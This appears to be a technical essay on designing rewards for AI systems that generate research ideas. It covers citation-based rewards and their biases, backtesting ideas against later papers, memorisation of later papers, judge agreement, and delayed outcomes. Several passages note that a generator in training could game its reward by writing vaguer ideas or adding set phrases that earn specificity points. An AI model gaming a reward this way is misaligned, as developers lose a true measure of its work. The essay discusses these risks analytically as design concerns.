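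Matching papers by date removes the head start that older papers have, but not the effect of early luck. Luck unrelated to the text lowers the reward model's accuracy without favouring any kind of idea. Signs of fame in the text, such as a well-known product name, do create a bias.

The choice of prompts can add another bias. Tong and colleagues' prompts contain highly cited papers, and anyone who carries out a follow-up to one of them will probably cite it. Matching the labels better would not change this, but a developer could draw the starting papers from the full range of citation counts.

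### Field size and fashion

A paper on a topic with a thousand active researchers can get more citations than a paper on a topic with fifty. GRPO cancels much of this difference if all the ideas in a group address the same research goal.

A citation reward can favor fashionable methods. If one idea uses a large language model and another uses an older statistical technique, the first may score higher because papers about language models attract more citations. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, review evidence that citations tend to be higher for "hot" topics and vary with the length of a paper's title. They worry that researchers who chase citations will work on whatever is in vogue, and training a generator on citations would push it in the same direction.

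Matching by subcategory removes differences between broad fields, but a subcategory such as machine learning contains both popular and little-studied topics. Tong and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. A finer correction is to divide a paper's citations by the average for its topic and year. A paper with 30 citations on a topic that averages 60 then scores 0.5, while one with 12 citations on a topic that averages 6 scores 2. However, the averages become unreliable when topics are very narrow.

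### Short citation windows

A developer has to stop counting citations at some point, and early counts favour familiar work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, measured the novelty of 1,056,936 papers from 2001. They checked whether each paper's reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and took into account how difficult each combination was to make.

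Wang and colleagues found that novel papers gained recognition later than other papers. These papers were less likely to be among the most cited over a short period, but more likely to reach the top 1% by citations in the long run.

Some papers take much longer to attract citations. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (Ke et al., 2015) examined 22 million papers and found a continuous range of delays, rather than a few exceptional cases. Many papers that became important late did so outside their original field.

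Dividing citations by a paper's age still leaves a bias against papers that are slow to gain citations. Suppose a paper has 3 citations after two years and 160 after ten. In the five-bin scheme that Kale and colleagues use, its average after two years is 1.5 citations a year, which puts it in the low bin with a reward of 1.25. After ten years its average is 16 a year, which puts it in the high bin with a reward of 3.75. Matching by publication date gives both papers in a pair the same amount of time to collect citations, but a slow starter still loses to a quick one.

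Using only papers that are at least ten years old would include the citations of most slow starters. But the reward model would then learn the tastes of a decade ago, and cumulative advantage would have had longer to skew the counts. To measure the effect of a short window, a developer could train two reward models on the same old papers, one with citations from the first two years and one with citations from the first ten. Ideas that the two models rank very differently would show which kinds of work the short window penalizes.

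### Citations and replicability

A citation reward can favor findings that don't replicate. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared 80 papers from three replication projects covering psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not change significantly after the failures became public. Of the later citations examined, only 12% acknowledged the failure.

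Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting, though they note that their data cannot establish the cause. Experts who bet beforehand on whether the papers would replicate had less confidence in the more cited ones.

The blog post *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), which shares its title with the paper it discusses, points out that the paper's press release misreported a difference of 153 citations as "153 times more". It also quotes Carol Ting's objection that the analysis treats every non-significant replication as proof of a false finding.

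A bigger problem is that the result depends on which papers are compared. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that the gap is small and not significant when the psychology project is analysed alone. In Dougherty and Horne's larger set of 190 replications, 80 succeeded. Citations did not predict success, and the data favoured no relationship by 13 to 1. The safest conclusion is that citations are almost useless for predicting whether a finding will replicate. The evidence that more-cited findings replicate less often is much weaker.

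Citation counts are also slow to adjust when a paper's findings are challenged. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) used 228 papers to estimate that a published replication failure reduced citations by 14% on average. Under Tong and colleagues' 30% rule, cutting the higher count in a pair by 14% would never change which paper wins. Published criticism seems to have even less effect. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (2024) found no evidence that a critical letter affects a paper's later citations.

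Matching by field and month cannot remove this bias, because a true finding and a false one can share both. Distinguishing them requires a separate test of the finding.

### Manipulated counts

Authors can cite themselves, trade citations with colleagues or buy them, and reviewers can ask for references to their own work. Dougherty and Horne note that advice on gaming citation counts is easy to find.

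Papers with few citations are the easiest to manipulate. Under Tong and colleagues' rule, two papers with 12 citations each do not form a training pair. If one of them gains eight arranged citations, the counts become 20 and 12, which meets both parts of the rule. Two papers with 100 citations each would still not form a pair if one gained the same eight.

Matching papers by field and date does not detect citation manipulation, such as self-citation and citation trading. A developer can exclude self-citations and count each citing research group only once. Manipulation that is unrelated to a paper's text only adds noise. But if authors who trade citations also tend to write formulaic papers, the reward model will learn to favour formulaic papers.

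### Language models that favour prestige

Some bias may exist before a developer trains on citations. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, gave eight language models a research question and ten papers, and asked for the best paper. They then swapped the details that signal prestige (venue, citation count, and the authors' affiliations and h-indices) between high- and low-prestige papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged. An h-index combines how much an author has published with how often others cite it.

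The models changed their choice 39.2% of the time. This probably overstates the bias, because a model can give different answers to the same question and only 40.9% of the changes favoured a paper with higher apparent prestige. When Jinadu and colleagues instead inflated the prestige of mid-ranking papers, 21.7% of choices changed, and 68.2% of those changes favoured higher prestige. The models still chose the inflated papers only 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance.

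Citations also had less influence than the venue or the authors' h-indices. In a pilot with three small models, citations received a weight of 0.14, compared with 0.35 for the venue. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) looked at citations more directly and found that language models preferred highly cited papers to less cited ones, and papers that developed existing work to disruptive ones. Yet the papers the models recommended had fewer citations on average than the field's key literature.

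Telling a model to ignore prestige reduces its effect but does not eliminate it. The strictest instruction tested by Jinadu and colleagues lowered the share of changed choices from 44.2% to 31.4%. Mentions of prestige in the models' explanations fell much further, from 31.6% to 7.6%, so a developer who checked only the explanations would think the problem was almost gone. Removing prestige details from the prompt is safer, although a model may still recognize a famous paper from its title.

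### The feedback loop

If many researchers use a citation-trained generator, its suggestions affect which papers they write and cite. Those citations then become labels for the next round of training.

Suppose two equally good papers, A and B, come out in the same month and subfield, and each opens a new topic. Researchers write 100 follow-ups a year to the two papers combined, and every follow-up cites the paper that opened its topic. By luck, 60 of the first year's follow-ups are to A and 40 are to B, a large enough gap for Tong and colleagues' rule to label A the winner.

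A developer trains a generator on these labels, and it proposes A's topic 90% of the time. Half of the researchers follow its suggestions, while the other half divide between the topics as everyone did the year before. In the second year, A receives

$$0.5 \times 60 + 0.5 \times 90 = 75$$

citations. The developer then retrains the generator on each year's new citations:

| Year | A's citations, rewarding raw counts | A's citations, rewarding citations per follow-up |
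|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 75 | 55 |
| 3 | 83 | 53 |
| 4 | 86 | 51 |

In the last column, the developer divides each paper's citations by the number of follow-ups on its topic. Both papers then score 1, so the generator proposes the two topics equally often and A's lead shrinks. Matching by field and date would have made no difference, because A and B already match on both.

When fewer researchers follow the generator, the loop runs more slowly but approaches the same split. If only 5% follow it, A reaches 64 citations in the fourth year instead of 86, but still moves towards 90. Without the generator, the split would stay at 60 to 40.

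The reward model would look accurate throughout, since it predicts that A will win and A does win. *Leading the Herd Astray* shows how this can happen, using an experiment with another artificial music market. Researchers inverted the songs' true popularity before showing it to new participants, 12,207 in all. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

A developer can weaken the loop by recording which papers began as the generator's suggestions and excluding their citations from new labels. The developer can also give some users, picked at random, ideas chosen without the citation reward. These users would be the equivalent of the independent listeners in the first music experiment, and their choices would show what researchers pursue when the reward has not influenced them.

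### The case for citations

Citations are useful as a reward because they exist for millions of papers and reflect the choices of many researchers instead of the opinions of a few judges. A developer may also want ideas that other people will use, and citations measure use more directly than a replication does.

Citations also agree with some other measures of quality. When Tong and colleagues trained their larger judge on citations, its accuracy at picking the paper with better peer-review scores rose from 76.8% to 88.5%, though review scores are themselves opinions.

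Citations are far more weakly linked to reliability. Dougherty and Horne analyzed 45,144 articles in the behavioural and brain sciences and found that citations did not predict errors in reported statistics. A model that used citations to predict the strength of a paper's statistical evidence explained only about 0.5% of the variation, and papers with more citations had slightly weaker evidence. Predicting replication success from citations was no more accurate than using the average success rate.

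Other easily obtained indicators are not much better. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* compared several ways of repeating a study or its analysis with other possible signs of credibility and found a median absolute correlation of only 0.08. Human and machine predictions of replicability correlated better with actual replicability, at a median of 0.23.

These correlations limit how much a developer can gain by using such measures to select ideas. If a measure and true reliability both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.08, keeping the tenth of ideas that score highest on the measure raises average reliability by only 0.14 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.23, the gain is 0.40 standard deviations.

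## Scoring ideas against the literature that came later

A citation reward measures how popular published work became. Backtesting checks whether researchers later pursued an idea like the generator's at all.

The approach goes back to 1986, when the information scientist Don Swanson compared two unconnected groups of medical papers. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less thick, and the other that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go white and numb in the cold, tend to have thick blood. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial three years later found that it helped some patients. This way of combining papers became known as literature-based discovery. A developer can avoid waiting years for a result by treating a past date as the present and checking ideas against the papers published since.

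### The procedure

Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, sets out rules for doing this so that different generators get comparable scores. The steps are:

1. Choose a cutoff date. Mao recommends going back at least four years, to give researchers time to act on an idea. Papers should count from the day they first went public. Conference years can mislead, because submissions to ICLR 2025 were online two months before NeurIPS 2024 took place.
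2. Generate ideas from earlier papers only. Today's citation counts and revised abstracts contain later information too, so the generator must not see them.
3. Freeze the ideas before anyone searches the later literature. Otherwise people tend to reword them towards what they know happened.
4. Retrieve later papers. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar texts, and the system keeps the 8 to 20 papers closest to each idea.
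5. Judge the matches. An AI judge usually reads the idea beside each paper and decides whether the paper did the same thing or only shares its topic.
6. Score each idea, for example with 1 for a match and 0 for none.

Each step leaves room for choices that can change which generator comes out ahead.

### Weighting matches by impact

Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, scored 200 machine-learning ideas from one model, Llama-3.3-70B. For half of them, the model read a paper and retrieved related work first. For the other half, it received only the name of a topic. Jiang compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from June 2023 to December 2025, and counted a match whenever the embeddings were similar enough, without a judge. Each paper has an impact score:

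$$h = 0.6c + 0.4v$$

Here $c$ is the paper's citation count, rescaled so that the most cited paper gets 1 and the least cited gets 0. The variable $v$ is 1 if the paper appeared at a top conference. An idea's score is the highest $h$ among its matches, or 0 if it has none.

| | Ideas with retrieval | Ideas from a topic name |
|---|---|---|
| Matched at least one later paper | 81% | 42% |
| Mean HindSight score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
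| AI judge's overall rating (1–10) | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| AI judge's novelty rating (1–10) | 6.68 | 7.11 |

The AI judge's ratings of overall quality did not differ significantly with and without retrieval, but the HindSight score was 2.5 times higher with retrieval. The score was higher with retrieval at every similarity threshold Jiang tried, though the ratio rose from 1.1 at a threshold of 0.93 to 3.8 at 0.965.

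The score reflects impact less than the formula suggests. The median idea with retrieval scored 0.403, and a top-conference paper with no citations already scores 0.4. A few very highly cited papers push $c$ close to zero for all the others, so the score depends mostly on the conference. Ranking the papers by citations would spread out the values of $c$, but any citation term would also bias the score towards fame and fashion.

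Among the ideas written with retrieval, the HindSight score had a correlation of −0.29 with the judge's novelty rating. Jiang concludes that AI judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That may be true, but a perfect judge of novelty could produce the same correlation, because unusual ideas have fewer later papers to match. Among the ideas written from a topic name, the correlation was −0.14 and not significant.

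The study also has a contamination problem. Its cutoff is June 2023, but Llama's training data run to December 2023, so the model could have trained on some of the papers it is supposed to anticipate. The paper wrongly calls these six months a safety margin. One of its best examples is an idea that matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation method with 1,397 citations that came out in August 2023. Both sets of ideas came from the same model, so contamination doesn't obviously explain the difference between their scores, but it could have raised both. Counting only papers from 2024 onwards would have avoided the problem.

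### Broad ideas are easier to match

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger backtest, IdeaForecastBench, in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* It has 624 episodes, one for each of 52 machine-learning topics at each of 12 monthly cutoffs. In each episode, a model proposes five ideas, and an AI judge compares them with papers from roughly the next four months.

The judge scores each pair of idea and paper from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: shared problem, shared method, and how specifically the paper carries out the idea. An idea matches a paper if the pair scores at least 5 out of 6 on problem and method combined, and at least 2 on specificity. The hit rate is the share of episodes in which at least one of the five ideas matched a paper.

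| Model | Hit rate, given recent abstracts | Hit rate, given a one-paragraph summary of the field | Share of all ideas matched, given the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.487 | 0.756 | 0.297 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.571 | 0.949 | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.615 | 0.954 | 0.553 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.226 | 0.532 | 0.172 |

It would be surprising if Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, really predicted later research better than GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues therefore asked an AI model to rate how general 832 of the ideas were, from 0 to 12, without showing it any later papers. With the summary prompt, the average rating was 3.58 for GPT-4.1's ideas and 6.58 for Qwen2.5-7B's.

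The same ratings are a reason to doubt the summary prompt. With all three models in this check, it had the highest hit rate but also produced the broadest ideas. When GPT-4.1 was given recent abstracts instead, its ideas averaged only 1.08 for generality.

The narrowest group of ideas matched a later paper 21% of the time and the broadest group 41%. Li and colleagues caution that this difference doesn't show how much of Qwen's lead comes from breadth, since the groups also differ in model, prompt and topic. If breadth does cause the difference, a generator trained on matches could nearly double its reward by writing more vaguely.

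A hit rate that counts five ideas as a success when any one of them matches later work can be high even if most ideas don't match. If each idea independently has a 30% chance of matching, at least one of five will match 83% of the time ($1 - 0.7^5$). For training, each idea should get its own score.

### Questions that later papers answered

Mao's own backtest covers the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system. The cutoff is the end of 2020, and the larger version checks questions against 5,754 later papers. An AI judge decides whether those papers answered each question, partly addressed it, raised it independently without resolving it, or did none of these. The first three results count as engagement. The judge also records whether later papers refuted the question's premise, which Mao treats as a success because the question targeted a mistake in the literature.

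Each generator in this comparison produced 125 questions. Two of the generators use a simple program to find pairs of abstracts with conflicting findings about the same object, such as one that reports a molecule in a planet's atmosphere and one that reports its absence. One of these generators then turns the conflict into a question with a fixed template, and the other uses GPT-4.1.

| Source of the questions | Engaged | Answered | Premise refuted |
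|---|---|---|---|
| Template applied to random papers | 73% | 11% | 0% |
| Template applied to highly cited papers | 87% | 26% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1, after reading a sample of abstracts | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Template applied to conflicting evidence | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1's wording of conflicting evidence | 74% | 39% | 13% |

Nearly three-quarters of the random questions received some attention, so a high engagement rate means little in an active field. GPT-4.1 on its own had the highest engagement rate, but later papers answered its questions about as rarely as the random ones. Only 5% of its questions named a specific object, compared with 95% when it worked from conflicting evidence. Rewarding a generator for answers rather than engagement would push it towards specific questions rather than broad ones.

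Mao's best example came from a more elaborate system that produced only ten questions. One was whether the very low water level reported for the planet HD 209458 b was real or an artifact of the analysis. Three later studies found that it was an artifact. However, the original question assumed the low water level was real, and a person who could have known the later results reworded it before the freeze. Mao published a log of these edits and acknowledged the problem.

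### Testing a theory's predictions

A later paper can match an idea and still show that it is wrong. Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, avoid this problem by backtesting predictions. Their system writes theories about AI research, each with one or two laws such as "X increases Y". For each law, a language model predicts about five results that should appear if the law is true, and specifies the comparison a paper must report to count as a test. The system then searches for later papers and marks each as supporting the prediction, contradicting it or providing no evidence.

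They evaluated the laws against 4,554 papers from July to December 2025. The generator, GPT-4.1, had training data up to June 2024 and access to papers up to June 2025, so neither included any of the test papers.

| Laws | Share with a relevant later test | Support among tested predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at accuracy, from the model's memory | 45% | 88% |
| Aimed at accuracy, from retrieved papers | 51% | 90% |
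| Aimed at novelty, from the model's memory | 4% | 34% |
| Aimed at novelty, from retrieved papers | 16% | 61% |

Retrieval helped the novel laws most. But later papers tested few of these laws, and those few may not be typical. Jansen and colleagues also note that unpublished failures make the support look stronger than it is.

A developer who turns this into a reward has to decide how to score untested laws. Suppose a law gets +1 if later papers support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if none test it. A novel law based on retrieved papers then averages roughly $0.16 \times (0.61 - 0.39) \approx 0.04$, while one aimed at accuracy averages $0.51 \times (0.90 - 0.10) \approx 0.41$. The accurate laws score about twelve times as high, mostly because researchers tested them more often and the results were seldom surprising. If the developer leaves out untested laws, the averages are 0.22 and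 0.80, a ratio of less than four.

### Training on later papers

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, used later papers, in this case machine-learning papers from 2024, to build training examples. For each one, language models extracted a research question, chose up to five of the papers it cited as inspiration, and wrote a proposal that someone might plausibly have made before doing the work. The models also wrote reasoning leading from those earlier papers to the proposal. The generator learned to produce the reasoning and the proposal from the question and those earlier papers.

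The test used 819 papers from 2025. An AI judge compared each new proposal with the ten most similar papers from that year, and the proposal received its best score, here out of 100. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B:

| Version | Alignment score |
|---|---|
| Prompting only | 63.0 |
| Trained on proposals | 65.1 |
| Trained on proposals, with all the reasoning first | 66.1 |
| Trained on proposals, with reasoning before each part | 69.7 |

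The full method gained 6.7 points, but it uses imitation, not reinforcement learning on outcomes. Training raises the log-probability of one target text, $\log p(\text{proposal} \mid \text{question, earlier papers})$. The generator produces no ideas of its own during training, and the alignment score is used only in the test. The generator therefore learns what proposals behind accepted papers look like, but gets no feedback on which of its own ideas nobody would pursue. If it came up with a different method that another later paper used, training would still favor the target text.

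Wang and colleagues chose imitation because the score is not differentiable, so they could not use it to calculate how to change each of the generator's weights. GRPO avoids this problem because it needs only the scores. With groups of eight, one pass through their 2,823 training examples would take about 226,000 judge comparisons, twice as many as Tong and colleagues needed for their citation reward. This would still cost far less than running experiments.

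The prompts also contain part of the answer. Each test question comes from a 2025 paper, so the generator is given a question that researchers would soon ask. The untrained 14B model scored 62.6 when given only the question and 51.3 when given only the earlier papers. A real user doesn't have next year's questions, so a more realistic test would provide only the earlier papers.

Besides the alignment score, some evidence came from graduate students, who preferred the trained model's proposals to those from prompting alone. They split evenly between its proposals and ones reconstructed from published papers, with 25 wins each and 10 ties. However, they were still judging promise rather than outcomes. A coding agent also carried out two high-scoring proposals, and one raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 4.17%, but two hand-picked successes are weak evidence about the typical proposal.

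Salimi and colleagues' debate reward showed that reinforcement learning on matches is possible. Li and colleagues also tried it, with less success. They find the five closest later papers and reward the best match, adding up to 0.1 for embedding similarity so that rewards still differ within a group that has no match. Their trained Qwen2.5-7B reached a hit rate of 0.545, below the base model's 0.571 when it read recent abstracts. The cause is unclear, but a conversion step appears to have cut the trained model's method descriptions to a median of four words before the judge saw them, so the test may have measured the conversion more than the training.

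### Keeping later papers out of the model

Contamination does more harm in training than in a one-off test. A generator that has memorized a later paper can earn the reward by recalling it. Training then strengthens recall, which doesn't help it generate ideas for research that hasn't been done yet.

The cleanest way to prevent leakage is to use a model whose training data end before the cutoff. This forces a compromise between using a newer model and having more papers to score against, since an older model leaves several years of later papers and the newest may leave only months. Reinforcement learning can also leak information, because rewards based on 2025 papers teach the model about 2025. The test cutoff therefore has to come after every paper used in training.

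If no clean model is available, the developer can compare a model's scores on papers from before and after its training data end. In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) asked models to work out a paper's main idea from its list of references. Overall, 36.0% of the hypotheses from a team of four models matched the real idea. The figure was 31.1% for the 236 papers that appeared after all of the models' knowledge cutoffs, though Chen and colleagues had to estimate some of those cutoffs. The models' memory of earlier papers may explain part of the drop, but the two groups of papers also differ in subject and date.

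Mao instead varied the cutoff, generating questions as of 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024. GPT-4.1's training data end in June 2024, so it could have read the answers to its questions from the earlier cutoffs but not from 2024. Later papers answered 14.7% of its questions from the earlier cutoffs and 16.0% of those from 2024, so there was no sign that memory helped. But with only 50 questions from 2024, the true rate for that year could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. GPT-4.1's questions were also so broad that remembering details would hardly have helped. Memory might help a generator that writes detailed proposals more.

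Only scoring ideas against papers that don't exist yet removes the doubt completely. On August 17, 2026, Mao froze 200 astronomy questions, 50 from each of four generators, and published digital fingerprints of the files so that anyone can detect a change. Papers from 2027 to 2030 will determine the scores, and the search for them can't begin before 2031. This prospective trial is far too slow to supply a training reward.

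### Making vagueness unprofitable

One remedy is to multiply an idea's score by how specific it is. Mao gives a question one point each for naming a particular object, including something measurable and setting up a test between explanations. A question with all three points scores 1 if later papers answer it, and a question with one point scores $0.5 \times 1/3 \approx 0.17$ if they partly address it. GPT-4.1's unaided questions scored no higher than random templates. But the third point depends on set phrases such as "or an artifact of", and a generator in training would soon learn to add them to every question.

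Mao also ran a test that is harder to fool, giving the judge each question along with papers retrieved for a different question. Reported engagement should have dropped to zero, but it fell only from 74% to 20%. For GPT-4.1's questions about conflicting evidence, it fell from 12 of 16 to 1 of 16, while for the template about highly cited papers it fell only from 11 to 5. A developer could score every idea against both its own papers and another idea's, then reward the difference, so that a vague idea that matches everything would get no reward. The same comparison with papers from before the cutoff would catch ideas that merely restate existing work.

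*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures how much help a generator needs to reach the idea in a particular later paper. The generator writes multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to each answer. A guide with access to the paper picks the answers, and each pick counts as $-\log_2 p$ bits of help, where $p$ is the probability the generator gave that answer. If the generator gives "computer vision" a 30% chance and the guide picks it, that counts as 1.74 bits. A strict judge accepts the final idea only if it includes the paper's central object and its defining mechanism.

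The best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits across 87 papers. Wen and colleagues prove that a generator that needs $K$ bits on average would reach the idea unaided with probability at least $2^{-K}$. For 69.9 bits that is about one in a billion trillion, though the true chance may be much higher. Hit rates above 90% in Li and colleagues' benchmark are consistent with this, because matching *some* paper on a topic is much easier than matching a chosen one. The number of bits could also serve as a graded reward, since it separates a near miss from a hopeless idea even when neither would match unaided.

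### Checking the judge

People disagree about what counts as a match. Mao had a professional annotation team and a non-expert label 90 questions, and they chose the same outcome less than half the time. Their agreement was κ = 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the main AI judge and the professionals was 0.26. Agreement between two newer AI models was 0.60, so comparing only AI judges would have made the labels look far more reliable than they are. In an earlier version of IdeaForecastBench, agreement among human annotators was similarly low, at 0.135.

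A figure such as "39% answered" therefore depends on the judge. Comparisons between generators are safer. The conflicting-evidence questions did better than GPT-4.1's unaided ones under all three AI judges that Mao tried. GRPO also relies on comparisons, so it can tolerate a judge that is equally lenient with every idea, but not one that is lenient only with vague ideas.

Small changes to the scoring rules can matter as much as the choice of judge. When Li and colleagues required 3 points for specificity instead of 2, Qwen3.5-9B's hit rate with the summary prompt fell from 0.532 to 0.050 under one judge and from 0.498 to 0.191 under another. Narrow yes-or-no conditions, like the required comparison in Jansen and colleagues' theory tests, should leave less to interpretation than a label such as "partly addressed". Two people should try the conditions on a sample before any AI judge uses them,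 because if they can't agree, there is no correct answer for the judge to learn.

### Ideas nobody pursued

An idea with no match in the later literature may be bad, or researchers may have lacked the money, interest or equipment to try it. One of Mao's questions was about carbon dioxide on the planets of the star TRAPPIST-1. Nobody could study this properly until the James Webb Space Telescope began observing, so if the launch had slipped by five years, the question would have scored zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score favours mainstream work for a similar reason.

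A longer window helps with ideas that are slow to catch on, but not with ones that never became fashionable. The developer can also treat unmatched ideas as unlabelled instead of failed, as with unpublished experiments, and leave them out when computing GRPO's advantages. But training then does nothing to discourage the generator from proposing ideas nobody would ever want to try.

Where experiments are affordable, the developer can measure how much this matters by testing a random sample of ideas that matched later papers and a random sample that didn't. If 10 of 50 matched ideas work and 8 of 50 unmatched ideas work, the reward is mostly training the generator to propose ideas that other researchers are likely to pursue.

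## Handling long delays and assigning credit

A backtest avoids waiting because the later papers already exist. A developer who relies on new results faces two problems, and solving one would not solve the other. The results arrive long after the idea. They also depend on many other factors, such as how researchers planned the test and how well they carried it out, so the results alone do not show how much credit the idea deserves.

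### How long results take

In machine learning, the wait for an outcome can be short. The research agent in *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) gets a score after five minutes of training on one GPU. Small models in *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) took between 50 minutes and 48 hours to train. A full research campaign by AI agents in *Athanor* (2026) lasted 104 hours and cost about $11,800.

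Replications take years. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology ran from 2013 to 2020 and repeated experiments from only 23 papers, as Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. In critical care medicine, the first attempt to reproduce a study typically appeared 4.6 years after the original, according to *Reproducibility of clinical research in critical care*. Waiting for a later paper that matches an idea can take as long, because someone has to do the work and publish it. Swedish studies of social interventions took an average of 65 months from start to publication, according to *Publication bias, time-lag bias, and place-of-publication bias in social intervention research*.

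Drugs take longer. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives about 10.5 years from the first phase of human trials to approval, for drugs that succeed. Such figures depend on the starting point. *Timelines of translational science* found a median of 8 years from the first trials to approval, but 36 years from the beginnings of the underlying technology. For training, the delay should be measured from when the generator proposes the idea.

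### Learning from an old generator's ideas

Suppose a developer retrains the generator every quarter and each result takes three years. Each training label then applies to an idea from a generator twelve versions old. At 100 ideas a quarter, the generator proposes 1,200 ideas before the first result arrives.

GRPO normally compares ideas that the current model has just written. With three-year-old ideas, it would adjust the probability of texts that the current model might never write. A safer approach is to train a reward model on the old ideas and their results, then use it to score the current generator's ideas. The reward model's predictions will become less reliable as the new ideas differ more from the old ones.

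The theory of bandit problems gives a rough idea of how much the delay hurts learning. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's payoff. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (2017) summarizes the standard result: delay adds a fixed amount to the payoff the learner misses if each option's average payoff stays the same, but multiplies the missed payoff if payoffs can change arbitrarily. In a stable field, the delay mainly affects the 1,200 ideas the developer chooses without feedback. After that, 100 results arrive every quarter, as they would without a delay. In a fast-moving field, many of those results will be out of date.

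Training on past events avoids the wait for outcomes. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B to forecast news events from articles published before a cutoff date. The model wrote four forecasts per event, and GRPO rewarded each with the logarithm of the probability it had given to what happened. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the average squared error fell by 27%. But the method is better suited to training a model that predicts results than to training the idea generator directly, because every new idea needs its own result, whereas one event's outcome can be used to score any number of forecasts.

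### Ideas with no result yet

Suppose a generator proposed 100 ideas two years ago, 50 on questions that are quick to test and 50 on slow ones, and 40% of each group are right. Experiments have confirmed 20 ideas so far. Statisticians call the ideas that don't have a result yet *censored*, because observation stopped before the result arrived.

| | Quick questions | Slow questions |
|---|---|---|
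| Proposed | 50 | 50 |
| Confirmed | 16 | 4 |
| Refuted | 24 | 6 |
| No result yet | 10 | 40 |
| Success rate, counting all unconfirmed ideas as failures | 32% | 8% |
| Success rate after weighting | 40% | 40% |

If the developer counts the other 80 ideas as failures, quick questions look four times as good as slow ones, and the generator learns to produce quick questions.

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, provides a correction:

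1. Estimate $S(t)$, the share of ideas still without a result after $t$ years. If 10% of slow ideas get a result in the first year and 11% of the rest get one in the second, $S(2) = 0.90 \times 0.89 \approx 0.80$. Working year by year lets newer ideas contribute to the first-year figure.
2. Give each idea that has a result a weight of $1/(1 - S(t))$. For slow questions this is $1/0.2 = 5$. For quick questions, where $S(2)$ is 0.2, it is 1.25.
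3. Train on the weighted results and leave out the ideas without one.

The 4 slow confirmations then count as 20 and the 6 refutations as 30, which gives the correct rate of 40%. This is the same inverse probability weighting that corrects for unpublished failures.

Dropping the unresolved ideas would also have given 40% here, but only because successes and failures arrived equally fast within each half. Suppose instead that 40% of the slow successes had arrived but only 10% of the slow failures. The developer would have 8 confirmations and 3 refutations, an apparent success rate of 73%. Weighting each confirmation by 2.5 and each refutation by 10 would restore the true rate, but estimating these weights requires an older set of ideas whose results are all in.

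Some outcomes never announce a failure. An idea without a matching paper just stays unmatched, much as a person who clicks on an advertisement may buy the product weeks later or never. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) dealt with this by adding a second model that predicts the delay, which helps to tell a failure from a case where it is too early to know. Let $p$ be the chance that an idea eventually succeeds, and let $S(t)$ now be the share of eventual successes that take longer than $t$ years. By Bayes' rule, an idea with no success so far still has this chance of succeeding:

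$$\frac{p\,S(t)}{1 - p + p\,S(t)}$$

With the numbers above, the probability is 12% for a quick question and 35% for a slow one. The developer can train on these probabilities instead of zeros.

*Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) compared ways of handling unresolved cases on artificial data in which negative labels arrived faster than positive ones. With 6,400 examples, dropping unresolved cases or counting them as negative left the error rate about 2.5 percentage points above the best possible. Weighting and predicted labels both brought this gap towards zero, and predicted labels did better at every sample size because they also use the unresolved cases. But both methods relied on the true distribution of delays, which a developer would have to estimate.

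Weighting also cannot help with questions that no experiment could settle in the time available. Even where it works, its estimates are noisy. The estimate for slow questions comes from 4 successes in 10 results, which is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 69%.

Some ideas never get a result, for reasons unrelated to the idea itself. Errington and colleagues planned to repeat 193 experiments and completed 50, partly because none of the original papers described an experiment in enough detail to design the repeat. Developers should record such cases as missing, not failed. They should also record the date of every result, because a confirmed idea may later fail to replicate. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) addresses a similar problem in online shopping by treating a refund as a second delayed result after the purchase.

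#### Choosing how long to wait

Waiting longer gives more reliable labels but fewer of them. In a four-year project that produces ideas at a steady rate, waiting one year gives labels for 75% of the ideas, and waiting three years gives labels for 25%. In one of Gaikwad's simulations, where labels became more accurate over time, a moderate wait worked better than a short or a long one.

The developer can also pay to settle some ideas early. Gaikwad ranks cases by

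$$m(1 - m) \times P(\text{no result by the deadline})$$

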